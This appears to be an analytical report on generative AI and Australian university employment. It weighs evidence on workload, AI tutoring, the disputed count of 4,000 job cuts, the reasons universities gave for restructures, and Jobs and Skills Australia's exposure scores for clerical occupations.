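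AI can make a task faster without reducing the employee's workload. *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025), a report by the federal workforce agency Jobs and Skills Australia, explains that an employer can turn the saved time into more output, other duties or shorter working hours. An enquiries officer who answers emails twice as fast might get twice as many. Management's claim that AI saves time and the union's claim that work has become more intense could then both be true.

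The union's claim about the quality of work has the least research supporting it. The poor literature reviews support it somewhat, but they concern only a few physicists and one task.

Management's claim that staff need AI skills is much easier to accept, and the union seems to agree, since it is demanding training. In a national survey of science and engineering academics reported in *All things are ready, if our mind be so* (2024), 37 per cent had not tested their own assessments in an AI app.

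### AI tutors and student engagement

The UNSW trial also produced data on AI tutoring. In one course, 115 students had more than 41,000 interactions with ChatGPT over 10 weeks, or about 36 per student each week. Students reported feeling more comfortable with AI by the end of the term.

The number of interactions suggests that students were engaged, but it has other possible explanations. One conversation can contain many interactions, a few keen students may account for most of them, and the course may have required students to use the tool. UNSW did not report whether students learned more, attended more classes or asked their tutors fewer questions.

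Many students already use AI for help that a tutor might otherwise give. Nearly half of the 6,960 students surveyed at four Australian universities between August and October 2024 used AI for feedback, according to Open Forum's *How students use* (2025). This complicates John Buchanan's objection to universities referring students to chatbots, since many students were already using them on their own. But the survey does not show that they would choose a chatbot if a tutor were just as easy to reach.

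The evidence that AI harms learning comes mostly from teachers' impressions. Academics quoted in the software engineering review worried that students were relying on AI to think for them and missing the useful struggle of working through a problem. The STEM study suggests that AI can hide students' weaknesses in existing assessments. Nina Bhardwaj at the University of New England (UNE) is interviewing students and lecturers across Australia about how AI changes learning, but she was midway through the project when UNE's *Trust, Technology and Tension* (2026) described it.

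A better test would compare attendance and supervised exam results in similar classes with and without a chatbot. Sydney is unusually well placed to run one because its staff have built many Cogniti agents.

### Where the figure of 4,000 lost jobs comes from

The claim that Australian universities have lost nearly 4,000 jobs in two years comes from the World Socialist Web Site, which has given almost the same number for several different periods.

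A newspaper estimated that universities would lose 2.5 per cent of their academic, research and administrative jobs. The World Socialist Web Site (2025) thought the newspaper had relied on comments by Alison Barnes, the NTEU's national president. In August 2025, the site called the estimate a vast understatement because some universities were cutting more than 10 per cent, but a national average of 2.5 per cent is compatible with much deeper cuts at a few universities.

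A month later, after more announcements, World Socialist Web Site (2025) put the total at "close to 4,000" job cuts over the previous 10 months. In early 2026, the site's *Job cuts and restructuring continue at Australian universities* (2026) gave "almost 4,000" for 2025 alone and said hundreds more were under way. By November, its *More job cuts at Australian universities as Labor government intensifies its restructuring* (2026) gave "almost 4,000" for the previous two years.

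These figures can all be right only if there were almost no further losses after September 2025, and the site's own reports contradict that. The number is probably a running total of announced cuts that the site stopped updating. Nobody can check the number because the articles do not list the universities included.

A total based on announced job cuts can be too high, because universities often cut fewer jobs than they first propose. Wollongong reduced its planned cuts from 185 to 124, according to HR Leader, and Western Sydney announced up to 400 but cut nearly 200. Counting the original plans would overstate the losses at those two universities by about 260. In June 2026 Deakin withdrew a plan to cut more than 140 jobs, according to NTEU's *Union saves Deakin jobs after management pulls damaging plan* (2026).

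The total may also be too low, since it probably leaves out vacancies that universities never filled and casual staff who got no more work. AI could cause both kinds of loss, and they would be the hardest to notice.

### The reasons universities gave

University managers mostly blamed job cuts on a shortage of money. In April 2025, Western Sydney University and the University of Technology Sydney each proposed cutting about 400 jobs and cited constraints on their income, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inflated’ crisis spurs another 800 job cuts Down Under* (2025). The University of Technology Sydney wanted to save A$100 million.

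Universities gave the same explanation again in November 2026. The University of Melbourne planned to cut almost 180 jobs after an operating deficit of A$124 million the year before, and expected pressure from falling international student numbers. Five months after withdrawing its earlier plan, Deakin was preparing a voluntary redundancy program because it expected an annual revenue gap of A$200 million to A$250 million by 2029. Federation University was reviewing courses with few students and blamed a federal scheme that raised fees for arts degrees.

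The fall in international students followed changes in federal policy. In August 2024, the head of Universities Australia, which represents the universities, told a Senate committee that the government had issued 23 per cent fewer student visas over the past year. Times Higher Education's *Union and university body clash over job loss predictions* (2024) reported the organisation's warning that the policy could eliminate one in ten university jobs. Universities Australia was lobbying against the policy, so it had reason to emphasise the damage.

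Unions disputed how serious the financial shortages were. In Times Higher Education's *Are Australian universities crying wolf over their finances?*, an NTEU official said the Australian National University had overestimated its 2024 deficit by A$60 million. A branch president at the University of Southern Queensland said its losses were mainly depreciation and amortisation, which are accounting costs rather than cash payments. They argued that managers had exaggerated the financial problem, not that managers were secretly replacing people with software.

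These cuts therefore include no documented case of an Australian university eliminating a job because of AI, but AI may still have played a part. A university short of money may cut an enquiries team partly because it expects a chatbot to take over some of the work, and it would have little reason to say so during bargaining. Conversely, experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI risk to university jobs despite staff believing roles are safe* (2026), an article about British universities, warned that managers might use automation as a "justification" for cuts they wanted anyway.

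Staff may not learn the real reason for a restructure through consultation. When the NTEU challenged the restructure at the University of Technology Sydney, the Fair Work Commission held that the duty to consult did not require "some form of merits review" of management's decision.

A term in Western Sydney's in-principle deal could produce better evidence. It would require management to show which parts of a position description AI was replacing in a restructure, according to union slides quoted by the World Socialist Web Site. This would make it harder for management to misrepresent whether AI or the budget was behind a job cut. It would not save jobs by itself, and the site considered it worthless. The slides predate the final agreement, whose wording may differ.

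### Which university jobs are most exposed

Jobs and Skills Australia has estimated how much of each occupation's work generative AI could do. It scored every task from 0 to 1 for automation, meaning that AI does the task, and separately for augmentation, meaning that AI helps a person do it. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks. Fair Work Mate's *What Jobs Will AI Replace in Australia?* converts the agency's scores to a scale of 100:

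| Occupation | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Human resource clerks | 76 | 73 |
| Call or contact centre workers | 75 | 73 |
| General clerks | 71 | 68 |
| Accounting clerks | 71 | 74 |
| Payroll clerks | 68 | 70 |
| Primary school teachers | 32 | 63 |

The agency counts an automation score of 70 or more as high, and much of the routine office work that universities need scores in that range. It found that professional occupations were generally more open to augmentation.

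The table has no score for university lecturers, and primary teachers are a poor substitute because so much of their job is looking after children. Lecturers spend more time writing and marking, so their automation score could well be higher. Average scores are also misleading for casual academics. If a faculty hires someone only to answer students' questions, the relevant score is the one for that task.

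The scores do not measure how well AI would do a task or whether an employer would want AI to do it. They also reflect the technology of 2025, and the agency expected them to change as AI improved.

Across the Australian economy, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by 5.6 per cent between November 2022 and February 2026, compared with 9.5 per cent in the least exposed fifth, according to *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), a report by the federal employment department (DEWR). The department did not treat this as proof that AI had caused job losses, because routine office work was already declining as a share of employment and the pattern weakened under other measures of exposure.

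For Sydney, the estimates suggest that professional staff in routine administrative jobs have more to fear from automation than permanent academics do.
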